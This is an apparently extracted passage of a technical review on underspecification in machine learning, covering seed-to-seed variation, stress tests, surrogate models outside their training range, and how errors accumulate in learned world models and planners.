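D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The equation $x + y = 10$ is underspecified in the same sense. Both (5, 5) and (9, 1) satisfy it, but they give different values of $x - y$, which is a problem if someone needs that value.

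In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described how different models can fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For example, there are 142,506 ways to pick five variables out of 30 for a linear regression, and many of the resulting formulas may fit almost equally well but imply that different variables matter. Later researchers call such a collection of near-best models a Rashomon set. D'Amour and colleagues showed that ordinary retraining picks from such a set more or less arbitrarily, even in systems built for practical use.

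Underspecification differs from overfitting in that the models in an underspecified set all do well on held-out examples. An overfitted model does badly on them because it has learned chance patterns in its training examples.

Underspecification also differs from a change in the data that hurts every model alike. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious ones. Using the ink improves the ordinary test score, so training favors it in every copy of the network, and every copy should do worse on unmarked skin. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. In an underspecified problem, a network that ignored the ink would score just as well, so training would favor neither kind of network.

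Retraining a model several times helps distinguish a shared failure from an underspecified training procedure. If the copies all get worse by similar amounts on other data, the failure is shared, and if their results spread out, the procedure is underspecified. The copies can also get worse on average while spreading out, in which case both problems are present.

### Forecasting an epidemic from early cases

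D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example uses a standard model of an epidemic, which divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$):

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. They generated a whole epidemic from these equations, then fitted $\beta$ and $D$ to the early infection counts only. The equations are exactly right, so the only possible error is in the values of $\beta$ and $D$.

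Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the second equation becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I.$$

Infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and that difference is all the early data can determine. Later, infections peak when $S/N$ has fallen to $1/(\beta D)$. If hardly anyone was infected at the start, the share of the population infected at the peak is

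$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}.$$

Suppose that the early counts grow at a rate of 0.1 per day. All of these pairs fit:

| Days infectious, $D$ | Transmission rate, $\beta$ | Early growth rate | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 6.3% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 30% |

The forecasts differ by a factor of about 70, and a hospital planner would need to know which one to believe. A better fit to the same counts would hardly help. When 100 people in a population of a million are infected, the models with $D = 1$ and $D = 20$ differ by about one person, while random variation in a count of that size is around ten. Further training would determine $\beta - 1/D$ more precisely but leave $D$ as uncertain as before. Testing on held-out days from the same early weeks would not help either, because all three models would pass.

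Either data from later in the epidemic or a clinical study of how long patients stay infectious would settle the question. D'Amour and colleagues point out that epidemiologists who advise governments do use such outside information.

The example shows another problem with treating the spread of retrained models as an uncertainty. The fitted value of $D$ depends on where gradient descent starts. When D'Amour and colleagues drew the starting values from a different distribution, the distribution of forecasts changed too. The spread therefore partly reflected their choice of starting distribution, which has nothing to do with the disease.

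A procedure can be underspecified without any randomness in training. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues fitted 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from age, sex, body mass index and genetic variants. People tend to inherit certain variants together, so the team sorted the relevant ones into 129 groups, and each model used its own choice of one variant from each group. The models had similar accuracy on held-out British people, but their accuracy varied far more on people of other ancestries. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. As with a polynomial fit, retraining from new seeds would not have revealed these differences.

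### Retraining networks for images, language and health records

For neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues usually changed only the random seed. They checked that the resulting models scored about equally on the ordinary test, then ran stress tests on data chosen to differ from the training distribution in a specified way. The table gives either the standard deviation, labeled "spread", or the lowest and highest values.

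| Task | Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet-50 network | 50 | 75.9% correct, spread 0.1 points | Pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, spread 2.4 points |
| Photographs, larger BiT network | 30 | 86.2% correct, spread 0.1 points | Altered contrast: 46.2% correct, spread 1.9 points |
| Deciding whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with gender statistics: 0.26 to 0.51 |
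| Rating how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with gender statistics: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Predicting kidney injury | 15 | Best and worst 1.1 to 1.2 points apart | 1.6 to 2.0 points apart |

On the photographs, the spread grew about twentyfold, and a copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on the corrupted images. But the average ResNet-50 lost 56 points on pixelated images, more than 20 times the spread between copies. The copies share most of that loss, so picking a better seed would recover little of it.

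The language tests measured reliance on gender stereotypes about professions. For example, a network might rate "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT from five seeds, adapted each version 20 times, and checked how closely such ratings followed the share of women in each profession in US employment statistics. Some copies relied on the stereotype much more than others, but this had little to do with their accuracy, so high accuracy did not require relying on the stereotype.

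The medical-imaging results are weaker evidence. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs varied more on images from a camera type not used in training than on the ordinary test, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-disease classifier also seemed to vary more within certain skin types. The extra variation was hard to attribute to chance for one type, with 798 test images (p = 0.03), but chance could easily explain it for another, with 437 images (p = 0.29).

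The kidney injury networks were trained on the hospital records of 703,782 US veterans. The stress test shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that do not bear directly on the diagnosis, since both partly reflect hospital routine. The 15 models were three network designs with five seeds each, and much of the gap in the table comes from differences between the designs. Among the five networks of one design, the LSTM, the gap was only 0.2 to 0.3 points on the ordinary test and 0.4 to 0.5 on the stress test.

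Individual decisions were less stable than those gaps suggest. D'Amour and colleagues took two LSTMs that differed only in their seeds, moved early-morning records to the late evening and removed the extra blood tests. These changes eliminated 1,700 of one network's warnings and 1,663 of the other's, but only 646 of the eliminated warnings were for the same patient at the same time in both networks.

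### Newer evidence from speech and language models

The speech experiment mentioned at the start is very similar. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model to 460 hours of clean LibriSpeech recordings, using six seeds. All six runs began from identical weights, so the seed affected only the order of the examples and dropout. On Common Voice, another collection, the six copies' error rates spanned 8.57 points, and the copy that did best on LibriSpeech did worst.

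Part of that increase arises because Common Voice is harder. Relative to the average error rate, the standard deviation rose about 17-fold, from 1.1% to 18.6%, while the raw range rose more than 200-fold. Across three seeds, a larger version of the model had a range of 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice.

Increasing the training data from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings increased the effect of the seed by 37%, but increasing it to 960 hours, with more varied recordings, reduced the effect. The seed had mattered more than a major design setting in 23 of 30 fairness comparisons, but at 960 hours it did so in only six. The variety of the recordings may matter more than the amount, but the experiment designed to separate the two was inconclusive.

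In studies of language models trained from scratch, the choice of seed made less difference, at least to average scores. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across seeds, except in two runs at the largest size whose training loss had spiked.

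The individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values of about 0.5. If each question has four options and the models choose them equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two copies give different answers to 37.5% of the questions, even though they get nearly the same number right.

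Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five copies of each of these models assigned to the next word. Between training steps 256 and 2,000, the copies' predictions diverged, although all of them were getting better at prediction. Copies of the larger models then slowly became more alike again, while copies of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. For rare words, the copies ended further apart than they had begun, which a test dominated by common words would not show.

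Differences between seeds may shrink in larger models, but they do not disappear. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged between 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tasks, but their scores on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds across many grammatical tests and training conditions, measuring learning on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, but in a tenth of cases it was 0.160 or more.

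### Physical surrogates outside their training range

For one simple kind of neural operator, a formula shows exactly what the test leaves open. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, consider Poisson's equation, whose input can be broken up into wave-like patterns. Pattern $i$ has strength $f_i$ and a number $\lambda_i$ that is larger for finer patterns. The exact solution multiplies each pattern by $1/\lambda_i$, and the network learns a function $h$ to do the same. The squared error in the solution's gradient is

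$$\sum_i \lambda_i\left(\frac{1}{\lambda_i} - h(\lambda_i)\right)^2 f_i^2.$$

If a pattern never occurs in the training or test inputs, its $f_i$ is zero and $h(\lambda_i)$ affects neither score. Suppose the data contain only patterns up to $\lambda = 50$, and two networks agree on all of them. Their test errors are then identical, even if at $\lambda = 100$ one returns the correct 0.01 and the other returns 0.05. On an input made only of that finer pattern at unit strength, the second network's gradient is off by $\sqrt{100} \times 0.04 = 0.4$, four times the size of the correct gradient.

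Car aerodynamics offers a more realistic case. Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, trained five kinds of surrogate on one set of simulated cars and tried them, without further training, on others. These are their errors in surface pressure:

| Surrogate | Cars like those in training | Other road cars (DrivAerNet++) | Sport utility vehicles |
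|---|---|---|---|
| GeoT | 0.037 | 1.271 | 0.845 |
| TSol | 0.042 | 1.020 | 0.733 |
| DoM | 0.186 | 0.794 | 0.687 |
| GINO | 0.268 | 0.865 | 0.582 |
| XMGN | 0.278 | 1.194 | 1.110 |

The two most accurate surrogates on familiar cars were not the best on either new dataset. But all five did badly on the new data, and the datasets also differ in solver, turbulence model and air speed, so much of the error could come from the change in physics rather than from underspecification.

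*AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) compares AI models of the atmosphere trained on historical records and driven by the sea temperatures and sea ice of 1979 to 2024. According to the review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), several of them reproduce the main features of that period, but their responses diverge when the sea surface is made uniformly warmer. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) reports that these tests use warmings of 2 and 4 degrees. There are no observations yet of a world that much warmer to show which model predicts it best, and they would come too late for the forecast to be useful.

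Models do not always fail outside their training range. Nguyen and Sandfeld (2026), in *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics*, trained a convolutional network on 100 simulations per dataset, and it performed reasonably well on new kinds of starting pattern as long as the equation and its parameters stayed the same. The surrogate in *In-Context Learning for Multi-Fidelity Multiscale Model Closure and Cross-Operator Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) had an average error of 3.66% inside its parameter range and 4.39% outside it, but it had the advantage of receiving five pairs of coarse and fine solutions of the same problem for each new case.

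Between these extremes, *One Operator to Rule Them All?* (2026) found that a neural solver's error grew smoothly as the boundary values moved away from those in training. For robot arms bent by cables, *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (2026) found that accuracy improved slightly just outside the training range before it fell. Far outside that range, a plain DeepONet became the most accurate model.

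The car, climate and robot comparisons are mostly between different designs. They are good evidence that performance on familiar data does not determine performance elsewhere, but weak evidence about how much the seed contributes. The effect also seems to depend on what changes. It was small when the governing equation stayed fixed or the model received examples of the new case, and large when the training data had barely covered something in the new inputs.

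### Stress tests and added constraints

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed around the model's intended use. One kind scores subgroups separately, such as skin types. Another scores the model on data altered in a chosen way. A third compares predictions for matched inputs whose answers should be related, which suits surrogates because it can work without a reference solution. For example, changing the angle of attack of the symmetrical NACA 0012 wing section from 5° to −5° should reverse the lift and leave the drag unchanged. If a network's predictions break this symmetry, at least one of them is wrong, but both could still be wrong if they satisfy it.

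A symmetry can be tested only after someone has thought of it. General-purpose stress tests are a poor substitute, because a good result on one often doesn't predict a good result on another. D'Amour and colleagues tested 100 language models on text with spelling errors, added negations and misleading word overlap, and found that most scores on different tests were only weakly correlated.

Extra constraints can remove unwanted models before the test. In the epidemic example, measuring $D$ independently leaves one value of $\beta$. *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (2026) gives a physical example with networks that predict the forces between atoms in a crystal. All four learned models had small force errors on held-out data, but in the larger simulations the atoms eventually left the crystal arrangement. More training data made little difference.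 The simulations improved considerably with an added energy term that is zero near the training data and pulls the atoms back when they move much further away. This works because the modeller already knows that the crystal should hold together.

Constraining a model by removing an input does not remove the information if other inputs carry it. D'Amour and colleagues retrained a kidney model without the time of day, and it scored as well as the others. But another small network could still predict the time of day correctly in 85% of cases from the model's internal values, because the pattern of blood tests indicates it.

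### Selecting a copy, or comparing several

If the copies differ on a stress test, an engineer could keep the best one, which can work better than averaging their predictions. On pixelated images, the combined prediction of all 50 ResNet-50 networks never did as well as the best single network. But an engineer can only select a good model if training has produced one. If the scores are roughly normal, the best of the 50 should be about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or about 25% correct, compared with 76% on clean images.

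The copy that scores best on a stress test may also have been lucky. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a network's answer provably stays the same under small changes to an image, and checked whether the best seeds on one test set were also the best on another. The correlation between the two sets was at least 0.966 for handwritten digits but as low as 0.311 for images of frost on Mars. An engineer who selects a copy this way therefore needs fresh data of the same kind to confirm the choice.

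The same caution applies when comparing model designs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between seeds to the usual test of whether one medical-imaging model beats another, so showing that one is better requires stronger evidence.

Disagreement between copies of a model can be measured without knowing the correct answers, and it gives some warning of trouble on new inputs. Pairs of ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs from 113 categories and on 50.9% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows the same categories in unusual settings.

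But many errors did not show up as disagreement between copies. On ObjectNet, two copies agreed on 49.1% of images, while a single copy was right on only 25.9%. The two copies must therefore have given the same wrong answer on at least 23% of images, even if they agreed on every image that a copy got right. The larger BiT networks disagreed less and were right more often, and the same calculation again gives about 23%.

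Disagreement also gives every difference the same weight. Two surrogates might disagree about the pressure behind a car's door mirror, which barely affects the drag, and agree on a wrong pressure at the rear window, which affects it a lot. For Poisson's equation, Dong and Cheng can instead predict the error without solving it, because they know that the correct multiplier is $1/\lambda$. They compare the network's multiplier with the correct one and weight the differences by the patterns in a new input. Their prediction followed the true error even for inputs with patterns outside the training range.

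Without such knowledge, the copies can agree only because of how they were trained. If every run in the epidemic example started close to $D = 1$ and $\beta = 1.1$, all of them would fit the early cases and forecast a peak of about 0.4% of the population, even if patients stayed infectious for 20 days and the true peak was 30%.

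## What can be checked when a learned world model is run forward over many steps?

A learned world model predicts one step ahead. A longer forecast is a rollout, in which each prediction becomes the input for the next step. Small errors can grow, so a high one-step score gives little assurance of accuracy at step 500. If engineers have a governing equation, they can check its residual at every step. Without one, they can compare rollouts with recorded ones, check conservation laws, run several copies of the model, and test whether it keeps track of the right state. These checks expose many bad models, but none of them puts an upper bound on the error of a new rollout.

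### How one-step errors accumulate

Let $u_t$ be the true state after $t$ steps, and let $\Phi$ be the rule that produces the next one, so that $u_{t+1} = \Phi(u_t)$. The model $f$ starts from the same state and produces $\hat u_{t+1} = f(\hat u_t)$. The error is $e_t = \|\hat u_t - u_t\|$. Adding and subtracting $f(u_t)$ gives

$$e_{t+1} \le \|f(\hat u_t) - f(u_t)\| + \|f(u_t) - \Phi(u_t)\| \le L\,e_t + \varepsilon.$$

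The first term is the old error, which a step can multiply by at most the growth factor $L$. The second is the new error, which is at most $\varepsilon$. If the rollout starts from the exact state, then after $T$ steps

$$e_T \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{T-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1},$$

or $T\varepsilon$ if $L = 1$. Suppose each step adds a new error of 0.1%.

| Growth factor | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 50 steps |
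|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65% | 0.99% |
| 1.0 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 1.1 | 1.6% | 116% |

If each step multiplies the existing error by 0.9, old errors shrink and the bound never exceeds 1%, however long the run, but with a factor of 1.1 the bound is too large to be useful by step 50.

A test score can't be used as the $\varepsilon$ in this formula, because the score is an average over recorded states and $\varepsilon$ has to cover the worst state on the true path. The derivation can also go through $\Phi(\hat u_t)$ instead of $f(u_t)$. Then $L$ is a property of the real system, which may be easier to study, but $\varepsilon$ has to hold at the states the rollout reaches, and these may be unlike any in the training data.

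In *Bridging Spectral Operator Learning and U-Net Hierarchies* (2026), Hernández Noguera, Ferdaus and colleagues added small random disturbances to the inputs of neural operators for fluid flow and measured how much the disturbances grew in one step. For a Fourier neural operator, the growth factor was about 1.84, so the error after ten steps could reach about 530 times the one-step error. Its rollouts diverged on all 200 test flows within 100 steps.

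However, the measured growth factor was a poor predictor of which network would fail. Their own network had a factor between 8 and 11, yet its rollouts stayed bounded. They attribute most of this high value to a design that adds a predicted change to the current state, but adding the current state can raise a growth factor by at most 1. The rollouts probably stayed bounded because the factor describes worst-case growth and the network's actual errors grew more slowly.

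They also prove that if no step changes the state by more than $\delta$, the rollout after $T$ steps is within $T\delta$ of its starting point. They use this as a limit on error growth, but it only limits how far the rollout moves. A network that always predicts no change has $\delta = 0$ and is wrong whenever the flow changes. A rollout can also stay bounded without being accurate. The flow's energy had grown 4.8-fold by step 100, and the recorded flows contain only 20 time steps, so the later steps could not be checked against them.

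In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, the real growth factor is above 1, so even an excellent model loses the exact trajectory. Over a long rollout, it can at best get the averages and extremes right.

### The simulation lemma

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that earn reward. Kearns and Singh introduced a bound for this setting, the simulation lemma, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). It bounds how much the total reward $V$ earned by a policy, a fixed rule for choosing actions, can differ between the model and reality.

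Let each reward lie between 0 and 1, and let a reward $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. Suppose that the model has the rewards right. Suppose also that, for every state and action, its probability for any set of next states is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. In a common form, the lemma is

$$|V_{\text{model}} - V_{\text{real}}| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

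One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ counts the steps at which the model can make an error, and the other is the most reward that an error can affect from then on. With $\gamma = 0.98$, a horizon of about 50 steps, the largest possible total reward is 50. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 then allows an error of up to 2.45, or about 5% of the maximum. The error can't grow exponentially because a wrong step can change the total by no more than the reward still to come.

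The difficult condition is that the error bound must hold for every state and action, including actions that nobody has tried. The lemma also suits models that predict probabilities better than deterministic ones. If a deterministic model places a robot's hand a millimetre from where it really goes, all of the model's probability is on the wrong state, so $\varepsilon = 1$ and the bound is useless. Versions that use the distance between states avoid this problem but need a growth factor again.

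### Checking a rollout against its equation

Hsiang and colleagues applied their certification method to a 25-step rollout of the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, in which a small neural operator advanced the field by 0.1 time units per step. The certified residual stayed below 10 for the first eight steps, then jumped to about 100,000 around steps 9 to 11, while the field's amplitude still looked moderate.

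Repeatedly feeding the network's output back into it had given the field sharp features, which the equation's fourth derivative amplifies. Making a ripple ten times narrower without changing its height multiplies its fourth derivative by 10,000, which is about the size of the jump. The certified intervals stayed narrow, within 4% for the largest residual and 15% for the root-mean-square residual, so the jump came from the network's output and not from a loose bound.

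Someone could easily have missed the failure in a plot of the field. The residual is a reason to discard everything after step eight, and computing it requires no reference solution.

The small residuals before the jump are weaker evidence, because the stability constant for this equation is far too large to turn them into a useful error bound. Each step also starts from the previous prediction, so a later step can satisfy the equation well while continuing from the wrong state.

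### Accurate steps, failed simulations

Climate models provide the best evidence on how one-step accuracy relates to long-run behaviour. In some of them, a neural network replaces one part of the calculation, such as the heating and moistening caused by small clouds. The network's offline error is its error when given correct inputs, while its coupled error is the error of the whole simulation, where its outputs affect its later inputs.

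In *Navigating the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 2,970 such networks, 330 for each of nine designs. They ran each one for a simulated year, about 17,500 steps of 30 minutes, on a planet covered by ocean. The coupled errors below are medians over the runs that did not crash.

| Design | Offline heating error (K/day) | Runs that lasted the year | Coupled temperature error (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
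| Standard | 1.93 | 43% | 3.5 |
| Trained on absolute instead of squared errors | 1.91 | 75% | 4.6 |
| No dropout | 1.85 | 28% | 2.5 |
| Trained on three climates | 1.93 | 70% | 3.2 |
| No information from the previous step | 2.50 | 10% | 4.3 |

The second and third designs had lower offline errors than the standard one. But training on absolute errors made the simulations more stable and less accurate, and removing dropout had the opposite effect. Training on three climates left the offline error unchanged and improved everything else.

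Offline error still helped predict coupled error in some comparisons. Among networks of the standard design whose runs finished, the rank correlation between the two was 0.86, but it fell to 0.35 without dropout. A modeller can therefore use offline error to discard poor networks but not to choose confidently between good ones.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, ran a similar test on a planet with continents. They compared an established network design with five adapted from winning entries in a competition that attracted about 700 teams. Most of the 90 networks ran stably for years, which is progress.

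Offline scores did not always predict how a model behaved when run forward. Copies trained from three different seeds had almost identical offline scores, yet in two cases one copy crashed in the fourth or fifth simulated year and the other two did not. Adding more input variables improved every design's offline score, but it made the design with the best offline scores crash within ten simulated days. Another design, which had drifted badly before the change, now had the lowest temperature error.

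In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026), Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues replaced the cloud calculation in the German climate model ICON. They measured offline skill by $R^2$.

| Training samples | Offline $R^2$ | Length of stable simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.67 | 5 days |
| 1 million | 0.69 | 4 months |
| 5 million | 0.72 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 0.73 | 6 years |
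| 20 million | 0.74 | At least 10 years |

In this experiment, a higher $R^2$ almost always went with a longer run. One exception was a smaller network with an $R^2$ of 0.713, which lasted two years, while a network with 0.722 lasted 1.3 years. But a gain of only 0.07 in $R^2$ separated a run of five days from a run of ten years, and nobody could have found the threshold without running the simulations.

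*Batched NN 4D-Var* (2026) describes neural networks that correct errors in a conventional weather forecasting model and keep learning from new observations while in use. One version substantially improved forecasts during 2024. But when the researchers froze the networks at different stages of training and tested them on 2025, the forecasts got steadily worse the longer the networks had trained. A test on the period that supplied the training data would have led to the opposite conclusion.

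According to *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025), models that perform well offline typically fail in simulations because they keep generating states that were absent from their training data. Each small error by the network shifts the simulated climate slightly, which makes the next input a little less like the training data. A held-out set of recorded inputs doesn't contain these states either.

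### Checks without a governing equation

Suppose a robot learns to fold laundry from camera images. Nobody has an equation for how one image follows from the last, so the engineer can't compute a residual. That rules out both the warning that exposed the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky failure and an error bound from a stability constant. The remaining checks either compare the model with recorded data or test a condition that every correct model must satisfy, but that a wrong model can satisfy too.

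**Held-out rollouts** are the most direct check. The engineer starts the model from many recorded states, runs it for as long as the application requires, and reports the error at each step. The weather study shows why the recordings should come from a later period or another site. If 100 rollouts all succeed, the failure rate is probably below 3%, but only for starting states and actions chosen in the same way. For a robot, those actions usually come from the program that collected the data.

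**Conservation laws** can be checked even when the rest of a system's equations are missing. A program can test whether a closed system's mass or energy stays constant without knowing the right answer. Passing is weak evidence that the prediction is correct, since a simulated pendulum can have exactly the right energy and be at the wrong end of its swing.

The conservation law also has to apply at the right scale. When Sarauer and colleagues forced their network to conserve water in every grid cell, the simulation stayed stable but its clouds were at the wrong heights. The conventional scheme conserves water only over a whole column of air, from which rain can fall.

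Building a constraint into the model changes what a check can reveal. Without a rule against negative amounts of water, the simulations crashed within days. With that rule and another that kept rates of change within the range seen in training, they ran for ten years. The output now always passes a test for negative water, so the useful figure is how often the rules take effect, which was typically at fewer than 0.1% of grid points per step.

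**Disagreement between copies** shows how quickly small differences grow. If five copies start from the same state and have spread widely by step 30, at least some of them are wrong by then. Agreement is less informative because the copies can share an error, even if their architectures differ. Lin, Hu and colleagues found strikingly similar biases across six architectures, all of which made the tropical air too dry.

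A model can also estimate its own error. The network that represents clouds in *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) does this, and the climate model relies more on a conventional scheme when the network's confidence is low. With noise also added to the training inputs, the simulations stayed stable for at least 20 years. Relying on a conventional scheme is not an option for a laundry robot, which does not have one.

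### Does the model keep track of the right state?

A model can predict the next step well without representing the state that later steps depend on. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

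The main experiment in "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" used taxi rides in Manhattan. Transformers were trained on turn-by-turn directions between intersections, and almost 100% of the next turns they predicted were legal. One test used pairs of routes that reach the same intersection by different streets and have the same destination. The same onward routes are legal from both, so a model that keeps track of the taxi's position should accept the same continuations. Another test introduced detours by replacing some of the model's chosen turns with random legal ones.

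| Training routes | Same continuations accepted | Valid routes without detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with varied traffic | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The three models look equally good until detours are added, when two of them fail almost completely. The test of matching continuations had flagged the same two. The third model was trained on random walks, which gave it far more varied routes, much as training on three climates gave the climate networks more varied weather.

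Even that model had not learned the real map. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map included streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's error rate produced a much more accurate map, so occasional mistakes do not explain the result.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. In Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not include distance. The same procedure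 recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

This means that success at predicting orbits is no evidence that the model will do well on a new task that depends on the same physics. Someone who only wants to know where a planet will be next month can still use the orbit predictions.

The failure also depends on the model's design. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols and never fully learned which symbols were close together in space. They used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the training inputs so that the network learned to handle small position errors like those in a rollout. Their network fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, when it received a long history of positions, but computed something close to Newton's force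 when they restricted it to the last few.

An ellipse and a force law can both predict how an orbit continues, but only the force law can predict where a spacecraft goes after it fires its engine, because the old ellipse no longer applies. World models used for planning have to predict the effects of actions like this one.

### How planners exploit a model's errors

A planner tries many sequences of actions in the model and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its reward, so the search favours plans with overestimated rewards.

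Suppose that 1,000 plans each have a true value of 10, and that the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 13.2. If the planner searches a million such plans, that figure rises to about 14.9. A more thorough search therefore makes the chosen plan's estimate less accurate, even though the model has not changed.

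Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose the model is exactly right except on one plan in 10,000, for which it predicts a value of 20 when the true value is 0. The average error is 0.002, and a test on 1,000 random plans would miss the problem about 90% of the time. Random sampling missed the spike in the diffusion–sorption residual in the same way. But a planner that compares 100,000 plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value will almost certainly choose a bad one.

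In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. The controller exploited the model's errors by moving in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. In the version of the model with the least randomness, it survived for about 2,090 time steps, but in the real game it lasted about 190, no better than random play. Making the model's predictions more random left much less opportunity for this, and a controller trained that way lasted about 1,090 steps in the real game.

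The average error on recorded data describes plans like the recorded ones, but the planner does not choose at random from those. This is why the simulation lemma requires accuracy for every state and action. An engineer can get a more relevant error measurement by carrying out the planner's chosen plans in the real system and comparing the results with the predictions. The engineer has to repeat this measurement after retraining the model or extending the search, because either change can lead the planner to plans with different errors.

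Replanning after every step also helps, because each new rollout starts from an observed state and errors have less time to grow. It is also common to penalize plans on which several copies of the model disagree. This prevents the planner from exploiting an error that only one copy makes, but not errors that the copies share.
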